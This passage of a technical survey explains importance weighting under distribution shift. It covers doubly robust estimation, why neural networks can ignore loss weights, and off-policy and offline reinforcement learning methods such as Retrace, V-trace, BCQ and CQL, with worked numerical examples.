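λ = √(2 · log(1/δ)/(n · E_q[w²])),

which brings the error within a constant factor of their limit for all estimators. In the example with a weight of 60 and δ = 0.05, this replaces the 60 with 18 for 100 examples, 34 for 1,000 and 48 for 10,000. That is more cautious than the best caps in the clipping table, as one would expect from a rule for the worst case. The rule requires knowing E_q[w²], but they also offer a version that sets λ from the data.

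### Doubly robust estimates

The remedies described so far change only the weights. A doubly robust estimate adds a model of the outcome, averages that model's predictions over new inputs, and uses weighted old examples only to correct the model's errors.

In the example with the weight of 60, suppose a fitted model predicts a loss of 0.8 at x = 2, where the true loss is 1. With plenty of new inputs, the average prediction is 0.48, which is 0.12 too low. The weighted corrections make up this difference on average. With 100 old examples, the average correction has a standard deviation of 0.12, compared with 0.60 for plain weighting, because the weight now multiplies an error of 0.2 instead of a loss of 1. If the weight is capped at 30, the bias is 0.06 instead of 0.30.

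For training a model f, the same idea gives the objective

(1/n_old) Σ ŵ(xᵢ) · [(yᵢ - f(xᵢ))² - (g(xᵢ) - f(xᵢ))²] + (1/n_new) Σ (g(x′ⱼ) - f(x′ⱼ))²,

where g is a preliminary model fitted to old data and ŵ is the estimated ratio. The last term treats the predictions of g as labels for the new inputs. The first corrects for the mistakes in those labels.

Lee and Ma (2025), in *Learning bounds for doubly-robust covariate shift adaptation*, proved the first error bounds for this method with a finite number of examples. Apart from terms that shrink with the sample sizes and grow with the complexity of the model family, the excess error on new data is at most

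4 · (error of ŵ) · (error of g),

with both errors measured as root-mean-square errors on the old inputs. If either estimate converges to the truth, the product vanishes. If both errors shrink as n^(-0.3), their product shrinks as n^(-0.6). At n = 10,000 and ignoring constants, that is 0.004, compared with 0.063 for one error alone. For correct models with a fixed number of parameters, Lee and Ma prove that the excess error shrinks as 1/n however poor ŵ and g are.

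Both results have serious limitations. They assume a correct model, and unweighted fitting often works well in that case too. Their bounds also grow with the largest estimated weight, and the 1/n bound grows with the square of that weight.

Double robustness does not protect against two models that are both slightly wrong. Kang and Schafer tested many doubly robust estimates in their simulated surveys, and none did better than the fitted outcome model alone. Where there are no old examples, the corrections vanish and the estimate depends entirely on how well g extrapolates.

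### Correct, abstain or collect new data

Correction is reasonable if the remaining bias and variance are both small enough for the decision at hand. With 100 old examples and a weight of 60, even the best cap leaves an error of 0.42 on a true loss of 0.60, which is too large for the estimate to be useful for most purposes.

If new outputs are unavailable, the alternative is to abstain. A predictor can decline to answer where old examples are scarce, or give wider prediction sets, as Wang and Goel's method does. Abstaining from a new policy means keeping the old one, which would be the safe choice for Rhee's stroke treatment policies.

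When new outputs can be collected, a few may be more useful than a large archive. In the same example, ten labelled points from the new distribution give an error of 0.15, and weighting takes about 1,500 old points to match that.

Adding new data also limits the weights on the old data. If a share α of the combined dataset comes from the new distribution, the dataset follows the mixture in Yamada and colleagues' formula, so the relative ratio is the exact weight and introduces no bias. With 5 percent new data, no weight exceeds 20, even in regions the old distribution doesn't cover.

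According to Lee and Ma, unlabelled new inputs mainly improve the estimated ratio, while labelled old examples mainly improve the outcome model. Neither shows what happens in a region with no old examples. Finding that out requires new outputs as well as new inputs. If inputs are easy to collect and labels are hard to get, it therefore makes sense to label the new inputs with the largest estimated weights.

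## Why neural networks can ignore the weights

Importance weights matter most when a model has to make errors somewhere, as a straight line does when fitted to a curve. But many neural networks have enough parameters to fit every training example, and a model with zero loss on each example also has zero weighted loss, whatever the weights. The importance weights then affect the order in which the network learns the examples, but often not the final result.

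Many different networks can fit the same data perfectly, so the result depends on which one training finds. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, studied this for squared error, starting with a linear model that has more parameters than examples. Gradient descent changes the parameters in small steps that reduce the loss. For this model, every step is a weighted sum of the training inputs, so the parameters always equal their starting values plus some combination of those inputs. If the inputs are linearly independent, only one such combination fits every output exactly. The weights on the examples affect how training reaches that solution, but not the solution itself. Zhai and colleagues proved nearly the same for very wide neural networks, and for weights that change during training, as long as each settles at a positive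 value.

### The maximum-margin separator

Classification needs a different argument because cross-entropy, the usual loss, never reaches zero. Suppose a linear classifier gives input x the score θ·x and predicts the label, +1 or -1, from the sign. Let z be the score multiplied by the true label, so z is positive when the prediction is right. The loss on one example is log(1 + exp(-z)), which is close to exp(-z) when z is large. If some θ classifies every example correctly, doubling θ doubles every z and lowers the loss. θ therefore keeps growing during training, but only its direction affects the boundary between the classes.

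Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that this direction converges to the maximum-margin separator, the boundary that lies as far as possible from the nearest examples.

1. As θ grows, exp(-z) shrinks fastest for examples far from the boundary, so the nearest ones soon account for almost all of the gradient.
2. In the long run, the direction of θ is therefore a combination of these nearest examples, which are known as support vectors.
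3. A separator built in this way from its own nearest examples is the maximum-margin separator.

Multiplying exp(-z) by a weight w gives exp(-(z - log w)), so a weight of 256 has the same effect as lowering z by about 5.5. This reduction is fixed while z grows without limit, so it matters less and less. Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, give a simpler explanation for whole-number weights. A weight of 3 is equivalent to three copies of the example, and copies do not move the maximum-margin separator.

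The effect of the weights can take a very long time to disappear. Training time here is the number of steps multiplied by their size, for very small steps. Suppose we fit the score ax + b to a negative example at x = -1 and a positive one at x = 1, using the loss exp(-z) and starting from a = b = 0. Without weights, the boundary stays at 0. With a weight of 256 on the positive example, the boundary starts close to the negative example and drifts back toward 0.

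| Training time | Weighted loss | Boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.83 | -0.70 |
| 10 | 0.10 | -0.47 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | -0.27 |
| 1 million | 0.000001 | -0.16 |
| 1 trillion | 10⁻¹² | -0.09 |

The classifier gets both examples right from the first step, so perfect training accuracy does not show that the weights have stopped mattering. Soudry and colleagues proved that the distance to the limit generally shrinks only as 1/log t, where t is the number of steps, while the loss shrinks as 1/t.

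### Cats against dogs

Byrd and Lipton (2019), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, tested whether ordinary nonlinear networks behave the same way. They trained an image network to tell cats from dogs, using 5,000 pictures of each from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. They tried 17 weightings of the two classes, from 256:1 to 1:256, and trained for 1,000 epochs (passes over the data). Early in training, the share of test images the network labelled as dogs followed the weights. By the end, most weightings gave results indistinguishable from unweighted training.

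Networks with different weights also agreed on 82 percent of test images, while networks that differed only in their random starting point agreed on 78 percent. This comparison is a little unfair because the 82 percent figure comes from majority votes over nine runs, which remove much of the random variation.

The effect of the weights also faded when they fine-tuned BERT, a pretrained language model, to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing. But with the more extreme weights, BERT's predictions took over 100 epochs to settle. People normally fine-tune it for 3 or 4 epochs, when the weights would still have an effect.

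Byrd and Lipton also tried several common changes to training.

| Change | Effect |
|---|---|
| Early stopping | The weights still influence predictions |
| L2 regularisation (a penalty on large parameters) | Restored some of their influence |
| Batch normalisation (rescaling the signals inside the network) | Some influence remained after 1,000 epochs, and vanished without it |
| Dropout (setting random hidden units to zero) | Restored none |
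| Subsampling (discarding examples of one class) | Clearly changed the predictions, unlike weighting |

L2 regularisation probably works by stopping the growth of the parameters, which dropout does not do. The influence of the importance weights then depends on the strength of the penalty, and the theory of importance weighting gives no way to choose it. Zhai and colleagues proved that, for wide networks and squared error, a penalty hardly helps if it is too weak to worsen the fit to the training data. If the training loss ends below ε, the predictions differ from those of unweighted training by at most an amount proportional to √ε. Byrd and Lipton could not explain the result for batch normalisation, because the networks that used it still had large parameters in the final layer.

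Subsampling works because it removes points that would otherwise constrain the boundary, whereas a point with even a tiny positive weight still constrains it. Byrd and Lipton discarded part of one class and used weights to compensate, but the weights did not restore the balance.

### Why weights help early in training

Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, trained a small network on four handwritten digits, with 100 examples each of two digits and 10 each of the other two. Without loss weights, the network could tell the two common digits apart by step 40, but the two rare ones only at step 183. With loss weights inversely proportional to each digit's frequency, it made balanced progress on all four by step 70.

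In a simplified network whose equations can be solved, the time needed to learn the difference between two classes depends on how common they are. If common classes have R times as many examples as rare ones, the network takes about √R times as long to learn the difference between two rare classes as between two common ones, or about three times as long when R is 10. Weights inversely proportional to the square root of class frequency make the two times equal. The network eventually reaches the same solution with or without weights.

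### From class weights to covariate shift

Because Byrd and Lipton weighted whole classes, their experiments concern label shift. The theory covers covariate shift as well. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, allow a different weight for every example, provided all of them lie between 1/M and M for some number M. For separable data and a linear model, they prove that the direction still converges to the maximum-margin separator, and that its distance from the limit after t steps is at most proportional to

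(log n + KL + M) / (γ · log t).

Here γ is the maximum margin, and KL measures how far the weights are from the support vectors' shares in the final solution. Weights that emphasise examples near the boundary therefore speed up convergence, but the final solution doesn't depend on the weights. If the data are not separable, the weights permanently affect the part of the solution that depends on the inseparable examples.

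Xu and colleagues also bound a network's error on new data. If the network classifies every old example correctly with margin γ, the main term of the bound is proportional to √(E_q[w²]/n)/γ, or roughly 1/(γ√ESS). Here w is the true probability ratio, regardless of the weights used in training. A large shift can therefore increase this bound even when the weights have no effect on the final network.

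Direct experiments on covariate shift are scarce. Vo (2025), in *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift*, repeated the cat and dog experiment and found that the effect of weighting had disappeared by about epoch 230. L2 regularisation again restored some of it, but dropout did not. Vo then trained networks to distinguish animals from vehicles, changing the ratio of cats to dogs or cars to trucks between training and testing. All the networks scored about 50 percent on the validation data, including one trained without any shift. Vo attributes this to the variety within each class, but a fault in the setup seems more likely because distinguishing animals from vehicles should be easy. The result is therefore weak evidence about the effect of weighting.

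The fading of the weights' effect does no harm if the network is also right about new inputs. Byrd and Lipton acknowledge that classifying cats and dogs is a mild test of this, because the correct label of a picture does not depend on the weights. So they flipped 5 percent of the training labels. If pictures labelled dog then have more than 19 times the weight of those labelled cat, the best weighted classifier calls even an obvious cat a dog, because the 5 percent of such cats labelled dog outweigh the 95 percent labelled cat (0.05 × 19 = 0.95). But the weights still had little effect, because the network memorised the wrong labels too.

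### Losses that preserve the weights

Wang and colleagues argue that the cause is the shape of the loss rather than the size of the network. Cross-entropy falls exponentially as z grows, which turns a weight into a fixed reduction in z. They replace its tail with a power law, so that for large z the loss is roughly 1/z^α. Doubling θ now divides every example's loss by the same factor, and the weights keep their relative influence. For separable data, the direction of θ converges to the one that minimises

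Σ wᵢ / zᵢ^α

among directions that classify every example correctly. In the two-point example with α = 1, the boundary converges to -0.73 instead of 0. Nacson, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, had already shown that convergence to the maximum-margin separator holds for many losses that fall faster than any power law, but not for losses with heavier tails.

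Ordinary importance weights are still not correct under the new loss. With α = 1, the ratio of the two z values in the example is only the cube root of the weight. Wang and colleagues analysed a label shift problem with two clusters of points in very many dimensions, and proved that weights close to the cube of the usual ratio can bring the error towards zero. When the imbalance is severe, the maximum-margin separator has an error of at least 1/8. Flattening, unlike cubing, moves the weights towards equality.

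They also trained networks beyond the point of 100 percent training accuracy, using a dataset with 10 times as many cats as dogs and a set of celebrity portraits in which the smallest group had 33 pictures. Their weighted loss beat weighted cross-entropy by up to 9 percentage points. Early stopping improved results with both losses, and cross-entropy on a subsampled, balanced dataset was also competitive, so changing the loss is one option among several.

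### Pretrained models

Later experiments with pretrained models show that heavy weights can also do harm. *The Group Robustness is in the Details* (2024) reports that giving more weight to the rarer class, or showing its examples more often, made accuracy on the worst-served group collapse during long fine-tuning on celebrity portraits and online comments. The paper suggests that the model overfits the few examples of the smallest group within the rare class. An old dataset with a handful of very large weights could have the same problem.

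The evidence on subsampling is mixed. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which fine-tuning pretrained models on a small balanced dataset made them more robust than fine-tuning on a large imbalanced one. It also cites a 2022 comparison in which resampling and reweighting were competitive on common benchmarks.

Weights do affect large language models in practice. *PriFT* (2026) compared two sources of token weights for fine-tuning on medical questions, using the same weighting rules for both. Weights from the frozen pretrained model worked better than weights from the model being trained, so the values of the weights must have mattered. *DataFlex* (2026) describes an earlier method that gives more weight to examples with higher loss and improves convergence and performance. Neither case involves ratios of new to old probabilities, so these results show that weights can influence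 a large model, but not that they correct a shift.

### Few passes or many

With replayed data, whether the importance weights lose their effect depends largely on how often the network trains on the same examples. This may well happen when a large network trains for hundreds of epochs on a small, fixed buffer, but it is unlikely when a language model sees each stored response only once or a few times.

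Ignoring the weights can defeat the purpose of training when the weights contain the reward. Wang (2026), in *Neural Networks of Outcome Weighted Learning for Individualized Treatment Rules*, trains networks to choose between two treatments using data from randomised trials. The label is the treatment a patient received, and the weight is the patient's outcome score divided by the probability of that treatment. A network that fits every label has learned which treatment each patient happened to receive, and the outcomes have little effect on what it learns. Penalties like Wang's can prevent this if they are strong enough to stop the network from fitting every label.

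The weights affect the network for longer when the records conflict. Suppose a buffer contains ten visits to exactly the same state, and the agent went left eight times and right twice. A network that predicts the action can't fit all ten records. If each right turn has a weight of 4 and each left turn a weight of 1, the predicted probability of going right is 0.5 instead of 0.2, however long training lasts. But if the ten states differ in small details, a large network can memorise the action taken in each one. Label noise therefore preserves the effect of the weights only when the network cannot fit the noise, as the experiment with flipped labels showed.

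The weights can also lose their effect when the targets are numerical, such as future reward. Squared error has a finite minimum, but Zhai and colleagues showed that the effect still fades if the network fits every target exactly. The weights continue to matter if noise, limited capacity or early stopping leaves some error, or if the targets keep changing during training.

If a small buffer is reused for many passes, subsampling it once before training may be more reliable than weighting. In the original three-value example, with weights of 1/6, 1 and 6, one could keep each old example with a probability equal to its weight divided by 6. The remaining examples would follow the new distribution, but they would make up only about 17 percent of the data, less than the 25.5 percent that the ESS formula gives for weighting. Drawing a fresh subsample every epoch would avoid discarding data permanently,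 but all the old examples would keep returning, and over many epochs the result would be much like weighting.

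## Learning from old trajectories in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, old data usually come as trajectories, in which each action affects later states as well as the next reward. Importance weights therefore multiply along a trajectory and become more unequal with every step. Many algorithms avoid these long products by using their own predictions as training targets, but an error in the prediction for one state can then spread to others.

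### The weight of a whole trajectory

Policy evaluation means estimating how much reward a new policy would collect, using records of an old one. The probability of a trajectory depends on the policy's choice of actions and on how the environment responds. The environment's probabilities are the same under both policies, so they cancel, and the weight of a trajectory is the product of the action ratios:

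w = [π(a₁|s₁)/μ(a₁|s₁)] · [π(a₂|s₂)/μ(a₂|s₂)] · …

Here π is the new policy and μ the old one. The calculation needs no model of the environment, but the variance of w can grow exponentially with the number of steps. If the squared ratio at each step averages 1.001 and the steps are independent, the ESS is 99.9 percent of the sample size for one step, 37 percent for 1,000 steps and 0.005 percent for 10,000. A million old trajectories of 10,000 steps then give about as much information as 46 new ones.

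*Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2018) gives an example in which reweighting old trajectories makes an easy question almost impossible to answer. An agent moves around a circle with an odd number of states and earns a reward of 1 for each clockwise step. Suppose the old policy moves clockwise with probability 0.6 and the new one with probability 0.4. The new policy earns 0.4 per step on average. But the squared ratio of the new policy's action probability to the old one's averages 1.17 per step, so after 100 steps the squared weight averages about 5 million, and it takes about 5 million old trajectories to match one new one.

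Dividing by the sum of the weights does not stop the variance from growing exponentially. Liu and colleagues also cite proofs that, in the worst case, any estimator's error must depend exponentially on the number of steps. A better method therefore has to exploit some structure in the problem.

### Weighting single rewards and single states

A reward at step 10 cannot depend on later actions, so it can be weighted using only the first ten ratios. This is called per-decision weighting, which Liu and colleagues credit to a 2000 paper by Doina Precup, Richard Sutton and Satinder Singh. It reduces the variance without changing the expected value. In the example with squared ratios of 1.001, the ESS for a reward at step 10 is 99 percent, however long the trajectory is, but for a reward at step 10,000 it is still 0.005 percent. Per-decision weighting therefore doesn't help in a game where the only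 reward comes at the end.

Discounting can offset the growth of the weights. Many algorithms multiply a reward t steps ahead by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is slightly below 1. This is enough if γ² times the average squared ratio is below 1. With γ = 0.99, the squared ratio can average up to about 1.02, far below the 1.17 in the circle example. A smaller γ would allow larger ratios, but the estimate would then largely ignore distant rewards.

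State-visit ratios remove the product. Each recorded step gets the ordinary covariate shift weight for a state-action pair, which is a state ratio times a single action ratio. The state ratio is the new policy's share of time in that state divided by the old policy's. On the circle, both policies visit all states equally often, so the state ratio is 1. Clockwise steps get a weight of 2/3 and anticlockwise steps a weight of 3/2, and the ESS is 86 percent of the recorded steps for trajectories of any length.

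The difficulty is estimating the state ratio. Methods such as KLIEP need a sample of new inputs, but here nobody has run the new policy. Liu and colleagues instead use the fact that, in the long run, a policy enters each state as often as it leaves it. The correct state ratio w(s) therefore satisfies

E_μ[(w(s) · π(a|s)/μ(a|s) - w(s′)) · f(s′)] = 0

for every function f, where s′ is the state that follows s. The algorithm searches for the f that violates this equation most and adjusts w to reduce the violation. It also rescales w to average 1, since otherwise w = 0 would be a solution. The ratio does not have to be perfect. If the set of functions includes the new policy's true value function, the largest violation is an upper limit on the error of the estimated reward.

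They tested the method on a simulated taxi with 2,000 possible states, a pendulum and traffic lights. In the taxi task it was almost as accurate as running the new policy, and it improved with longer trajectories while the trajectory and per-decision methods got worse. But the old policies in that task were mixtures of the new policy and a version of it from 50 training iterations earlier, so the shift was probably fairly mild.

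State-visit ratios lack the main advantage of action ratios, which a system can calculate exactly from recorded probabilities. They also require the old data to cover every state the new policy visits, and they only help if different trajectories pass through the same states. In the maze with five forks, only one sequence of turns leads to the final room, so the room's state-visit ratio is 19, the same as the product of the five action ratios. Language models have the same problem because their state is the whole text so far.

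Later work extended the approach. The DICE (distribution correction estimation) methods, beginning with DualDICE in 2019, estimate the ratio for state-action pairs, and DualDICE doesn't require the old policy's probabilities. *Statistically Efficient Advantage Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning in Infinite Horizons* (2022) uses a similar ratio to learn which actions are better than others, not only to evaluate a fixed policy.

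### Retrace and V-trace

Another way to avoid long products is to use only part of the recorded future and let a learned estimate stand in for the rest. This is called bootstrapping. Let Q(s, a) be the estimated future reward after taking action a in state s. The temporal-difference error compares this estimate with one that uses the next recorded reward:

δₜ = rₜ + γ · (average of Q(sₜ₊₁, ·) under π) - Q(sₜ, aₜ).

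A multi-step method moves Q(s₀, a₀) towards

Q(s₀, a₀) + δ₀ + γ · c₁ · δ₁ + γ² · c₁ · c₂ · δ₂ + …

Each factor c determines how much of the later record to use. *Safe and efficient off-policy reinforcement learning* (Munos, Harutyunyan and colleagues, 2016) compares four choices of c, where λ is a number between 0 and 1.

| Factor at each step | Variance | Convergence | Uses long returns when the policies are similar |
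|---|---|---|---|
| Full action ratio | High | For any two policies | Yes |
| λ | Low | Only if the policies are close | Yes |
| λ × new policy's probability (Tree Backup) | Low | For any two policies | No |
| λ × action ratio capped at 1 (Retrace) | Low | For any two policies | Yes |

Munos and colleagues proposed the last method, Retrace. Clipping weights usually adds bias, but in Retrace it doesn't change the values the method converges to. When Q is correct, each δ averages zero, and multiplying it by a clipped weight keeps that average at zero, so the expected update leaves correct values unchanged. They proved that each expected update multiplies the largest error by at most γ, for any pair of behavior and target policies. The proof assumes a separate value for every state-action pair, so it doesn't cover neural networks.

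Capping the ratios makes Retrace slower. On the circle with γ = 0.99 and λ = 1, the capped ratio averages 0.8, so the product over ten steps averages about 0.1. By the formula in the proof, halving the error takes about 14 updates, compared with 69 for a one-step method. With full ratios, one update would be enough on average, but the variance would be enormous. *Finite-Sample Analysis of Off-Policy TD-Learning via Generalized Bellman Operators* (2021) confirms that capping the ratio at 1 prevents an exponentially large factor in the variance.

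Some of this slowdown is avoidable. Suppose one action has a ratio of 0.1 and the next has a ratio of 10. The true product is 1, but Retrace caps the 10 at 1 and gives every later step a weight of at most 0.1. *Improving the Efficiency of Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning by Accounting for Past Decisions* (2021) points out that later steps cannot reverse such a cut. It proves convergence for a broader family of methods, in which each weight can depend on the whole path so far.

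V-trace applies a similar idea to methods that estimate only the value of each state, V(s). *IMPALA* (Espeholt, Soyer and colleagues, 2018) introduced it for a system in which many copies of an agent send trajectories to a central learner, which may have changed the policy several times before a trajectory arrives. The value of a state depends on which action the policy takes there, so V-trace also multiplies each temporal-difference error by an action ratio. It caps both this ratio and the factors c. The cap on c affects only the speed of learning, as in Retrace, but the cap on the extra ratio changes the values that V-trace converges to.

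With importance weights capped at ρ, V-trace learns the values of a policy that takes each action with probability proportional to the smaller of ρ · μ(a|s) and π(a|s), where μ is the old policy and π the new one. Suppose there are two actions, and the old policy takes the first with probability 0.1 and the new policy takes it with probability 0.9. With ρ = 1, V-trace evaluates a policy that takes each action half the time. If the first action gives a reward of 1 and the second gives nothing, the estimate for one step is 0.5, although the new policy's expected reward is 0.9. If the probabilities are instead 0.5 and 0.55, which is more typical of a short delay, the estimate is about 0.53, close to the correct value of 0.55. V-trace is therefore a reasonable choice for slightly stale data but a poor one for old archives.

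### Why value learning can diverge

Q-learning does not need action ratios at all. Its training target for a recorded step is

r + γ · max Q(s′, a′),

where the maximum is over the next action a′. The network itself calculates the maximum, and the recorded reward and next state are valid whichever policy chose the action. But the mix of state-action pairs in the buffer is still out of date.

A mismatch between the training data and the data a model is used on only affects where the model fits well in ordinary regression, but in Q-learning it also affects the training targets, because they contain the network's predictions for other state-action pairs. If the replay buffer has few examples of those pairs, training rarely corrects the predictions, and their errors spread through the targets to other value estimates.

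Leemon Baird's 1995 counterexample shows that the errors can grow without limit. In the version in Sutton and Barto's textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, there are six upper states and one lower state. One action leads to the lower state and the other to a random upper state. All rewards are zero, and γ is 0.99. The old policy visits all seven states equally often, while the new one always chooses the lower state. The model has eight parameters:

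- The value of upper state i is 2wᵢ + w₈.
- The value of the lower state is w₇ + 2w₈.

The true values are all zero, and the model represents them exactly when every parameter is zero. If w₇ starts at 10 and the other parameters start at 1, the model initially assigns each upper state a value of 3 and the lower state a value of 12.

1. The new policy would go from any upper state to the lower one, so each upper state has a target of 0.99 × 12 = 11.88. Its update raises w₈.
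2. The value of the lower state contains w₈ twice, so it rises too.
3. The lower state's own target is 0.99 times its current value, so its update lowers w₈ only slightly, and it accounts for only one update in seven.
4. The higher value of the lower state raises the targets of all the upper states, and the cycle repeats.

With a step size of 0.01 and updates averaged over the seven states, the values eventually double about every 290 updates. Covariate shift does less harm in ordinary regression, where a correct model with data everywhere needs no weights. Action ratios don't prevent the growth, because these updates already follow the new policy's actions. The values grow because the updates count all seven states equally, while the new policy would always be in the lower state after its first step. Training only there would bring that state's value down to zero.

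Sutton and Barto call the combination of function approximation, bootstrapping and off-policy data the "deadly triad", which can make training diverge. A lookup table avoids this because its states don't share parameters. Targets that are complete recorded returns don't contain the model's own errors. If the data come from the current policy, the agent updates the states it uses as targets often enough to correct them, at least in linear models. *Learning to Play* (2026) still describes the triad as a cause of divergence in deep reinforcement learning, but notes that on-policy training can also diverge.

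### How often deep networks diverge

Baird's example is artificial, and DQN learned to play Atari games even though it combines all three elements. *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad* (van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues, 2018) tested how common divergence is by training variants of DQN on 57 Atari games. It ran each of 336 settings three times per game, for more than 57,000 runs in total. Rewards were between -1 and 1 and γ was 0.99, so no true value could exceed 100. The paper called any larger estimate soft divergence.

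No run diverged to infinity, but soft divergence was common. It occurred in 61 percent of the runs with plain Q-learning, where several design choices made a large difference.

| Change to plain Q-learning | Runs with soft divergence |
|---|---|
| Using 10 recorded rewards before bootstrapping, instead of 1 | Fell from 94% to 21% |
| Using larger networks | Rose from 53% to 67% |
| Replaying steps with large errors more often | Rose from 52% to 77% |

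The result for network size is surprising because van Hasselt and colleagues had expected larger networks, which should behave more like a table, to diverge less. Even so, the larger networks played better.

The most effective remedies changed the targets. A target network, which is an older copy of the network, supplies the predictions in the targets, so an update doesn't immediately change its own target. Double Q-learning also uses one of the two networks to choose the next action and the other to evaluate it, which makes overestimates less likely. It reduced the rate of soft divergence to about 10 percent. The rate was 33 percent when choice and evaluation were separated but the older copy didn't supply the predictions.

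Many value estimates rose above a million and then returned to plausible levels. Van Hasselt and colleagues reproduced this pattern by adding a second parameter to a two-state example that diverges with one. The estimates first grew and then converged to the correct values. Runs with unrealistic values generally played worse, although some with estimates around 1,000 played reasonably well, presumably because the actions were still ranked in roughly the right order.

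In *Towards Characterizing Divergence in Deep Q-Learning*, Achiam, Knight and Abbeel (2019) analyse when an update shrinks the largest error across all state-action pairs. They used the analysis to design an algorithm that was stable on simulated robot tasks without target networks or multiple Q-networks, and that performed about as well as the best methods of the time or better. So deep Q-learning doesn't have to diverge, but its stability depends on how updating the prediction for one state-action pair changes the predictions for others.

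These results are only mildly reassuring about old data, because the agents in the Atari experiments kept playing throughout training and continually added new records to the buffer. An agent trained on a fixed dataset gets no new data to correct its mistakes.

### Overestimating actions that are not in the data

In offline reinforcement learning, the policy may consider an action in a state where the dataset has no example of it, so the network estimates the action's value from other data. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup call the resulting mistakes extrapolation error in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (2018). Reweighting can't fix this error, or any other caused by a lack of overlap, because the dataset has no matching examples to reweight.

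Q-learning picks the highest guess, so the guesses can cause harm even if they are not too high on average. Suppose ten actions all have a true value of 0, and the estimates have independent normal errors with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The highest estimate then averages 1.54. If this happens at every later state and γ is 0.99, the overestimate builds up to about 152. An agent that is still collecting data would try the overrated action, see a disappointing result and correct the estimate. In offline learning, the error stays and becomes part of other targets.

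Even data recorded from optimal behaviour can lead to a bad policy. In one example from Fujimoto and colleagues, the optimal behaviour alternates between two states. Action A in the first state earns 1 and leads to the second, where action B earns 0 and leads back to the first. Their learner estimates an action's value from recorded uses of the same action in similar states. With only one record of each action, it assigns A a value of 50.3 and B a value of 49.7 in both states (for γ = 0.99). Both values are correct for the recorded steps, but the learner chooses A in both states, which is not optimal.

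They then tested DDPG, a form of Q-learning for continuous actions, on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. They used three kinds of data:

- Final buffer: all one million steps from another agent's training, with a lot of random noise in the actions to make the data diverse.
- Concurrent: the same buffer that another DDPG agent was filling and learning from at the same time.
- Imitation: one million steps from a trained expert.

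In all three cases, the offline agent did significantly worse than the agent that collected the data. The concurrent experiment is the most striking because both agents used the same algorithm and the same data. They differed only in that one agent's actions determined what entered the buffer, so it could correct its own overestimates. The offline agent did worse in every trial. With expert data, the offline agent soon began to prefer actions that the expert never took, its value estimates diverged, and it failed to learn.

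Coverage seems to be the main reason. On two much simpler tasks, DDPG learned successfully from only 5,000 steps by a random policy, which were enough to cover the few relevant states and actions. Q-learning can therefore work offline, but good coverage is much harder to achieve when a robot has many joints or a patient's record has hundreds of features.

### Staying close to the data

Fujimoto and colleagues proposed batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ), which considers only actions similar to those in the data. BCQ trains a generative model to imitate the recorded actions in each state. The model generates several candidate actions, a second network adjusts each one slightly, and BCQ selects the one with the highest estimated value. BCQ also trains two Q-networks and gives more weight to the lower of their estimates, which makes the policy less likely to enter unfamiliar states.

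The number of candidate actions and the size of the adjustments to them determine how far BCQ's policy can move from the data. With one candidate and no adjustment, BCQ imitates the old policy. With unlimited candidates and adjustments, it becomes ordinary Q-learning and has the same problems. With larger adjustments in the imitation task, performance dropped and the value estimates became less stable.

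BCQ was the only method that matched or beat the data-collecting policy in every task, although plain imitation did best on expert data. In another test, the data came from an expert that acted at random 30 percent of the time and with added noise otherwise. After training on 100,000 steps, BCQ clearly beat this noisy expert, while ordinary Q-learning and imitation both did poorly. BCQ can beat the policy that collected its data because the best parts of different trajectories can sometimes be combined. If one run starts well but ends badly, and another passes through the same middle state and ends well, a constrained policy can follow the first run to that state and then switch to the second.

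In a deterministic environment with a table of values and complete trajectories, batch-constrained Q-learning provably finds the best policy that uses only recorded steps. It therefore does at least as well as the old policy from any recorded state. This guarantee does not extend to BCQ, the version that uses neural networks. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) tested the approach more widely and found that existing offline methods failed to beat the old policy when a single policy had produced all the data. Even in the original experiments, small changes to BCQ's settings sometimes made its value estimates unstable on one task.

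The constraint also prevents BCQ from finding the best action if the old policy never tried it, even if the network would have estimated its value correctly. We can't tell from offline data whether such an estimate is correct or too high.

*Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) takes a different approach, usually known as CQL. It allows any action but lowers the estimated values of actions that the data do not support. A common version adds this penalty to the usual training loss:

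α · [log Σ exp Q(s, a) - average of Q(s, a) over recorded actions],

where the sum runs over all actions. The first term is large if any action has a high value, so training pushes down the highest estimates. The second term pushes the values of recorded actions back up. Under some conditions, including slow changes to the policy, the resulting estimate of the policy's value is provably no higher than the truth. An unfamiliar action then has to look very good before the policy will choose it.

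The underestimate can be large, however. According to *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021), without approximation error it depends in each state on the sum over actions of

(π(a|s) - μ(a|s))² / μ(a|s).

This sum is the variance of the action ratio, which also determines the ESS. So although CQL uses no importance weights, it becomes more pessimistic where weighting becomes unreliable. With two actions, raising the probability of one from 0.5 to 0.9 gives a sum of 0.64, while raising it from 0.01 to 0.9 gives 80. The penalty is about 125 times as large in the second case, whether the rare action is good or bad. In experiments on two simulated robots with mixtures of random and expert data, CQL's performance fell as the share of random data rose.

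### Recent results

Rhee's 2026 study of stroke treatment tested these methods on real records, comparing CQL, BCQ, a third value-based method, imitation, and a model that generates actions from past trajectories. It used the same reward for all of them and found no evidence that any improved on the doctors' decisions. Each patient involved only two decisions, so long trajectories can't explain this result. The doctors were already following the guidelines in most cases, which left little room for improvement.

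The study also shows that a network's own value estimates can be unreliable. Across about 450 training runs, the Q-networks' estimates were 5 to 131 times as large as those from fitted Q-evaluation, which trains a separate network to evaluate the finished policy. The main algorithm, CQL, is supposed to underestimate values, so this gap is a reason to doubt its lower bound. But the ratio doesn't measure the actual error, because fitted Q-evaluation also bootstraps from old data and the true values are unknown.

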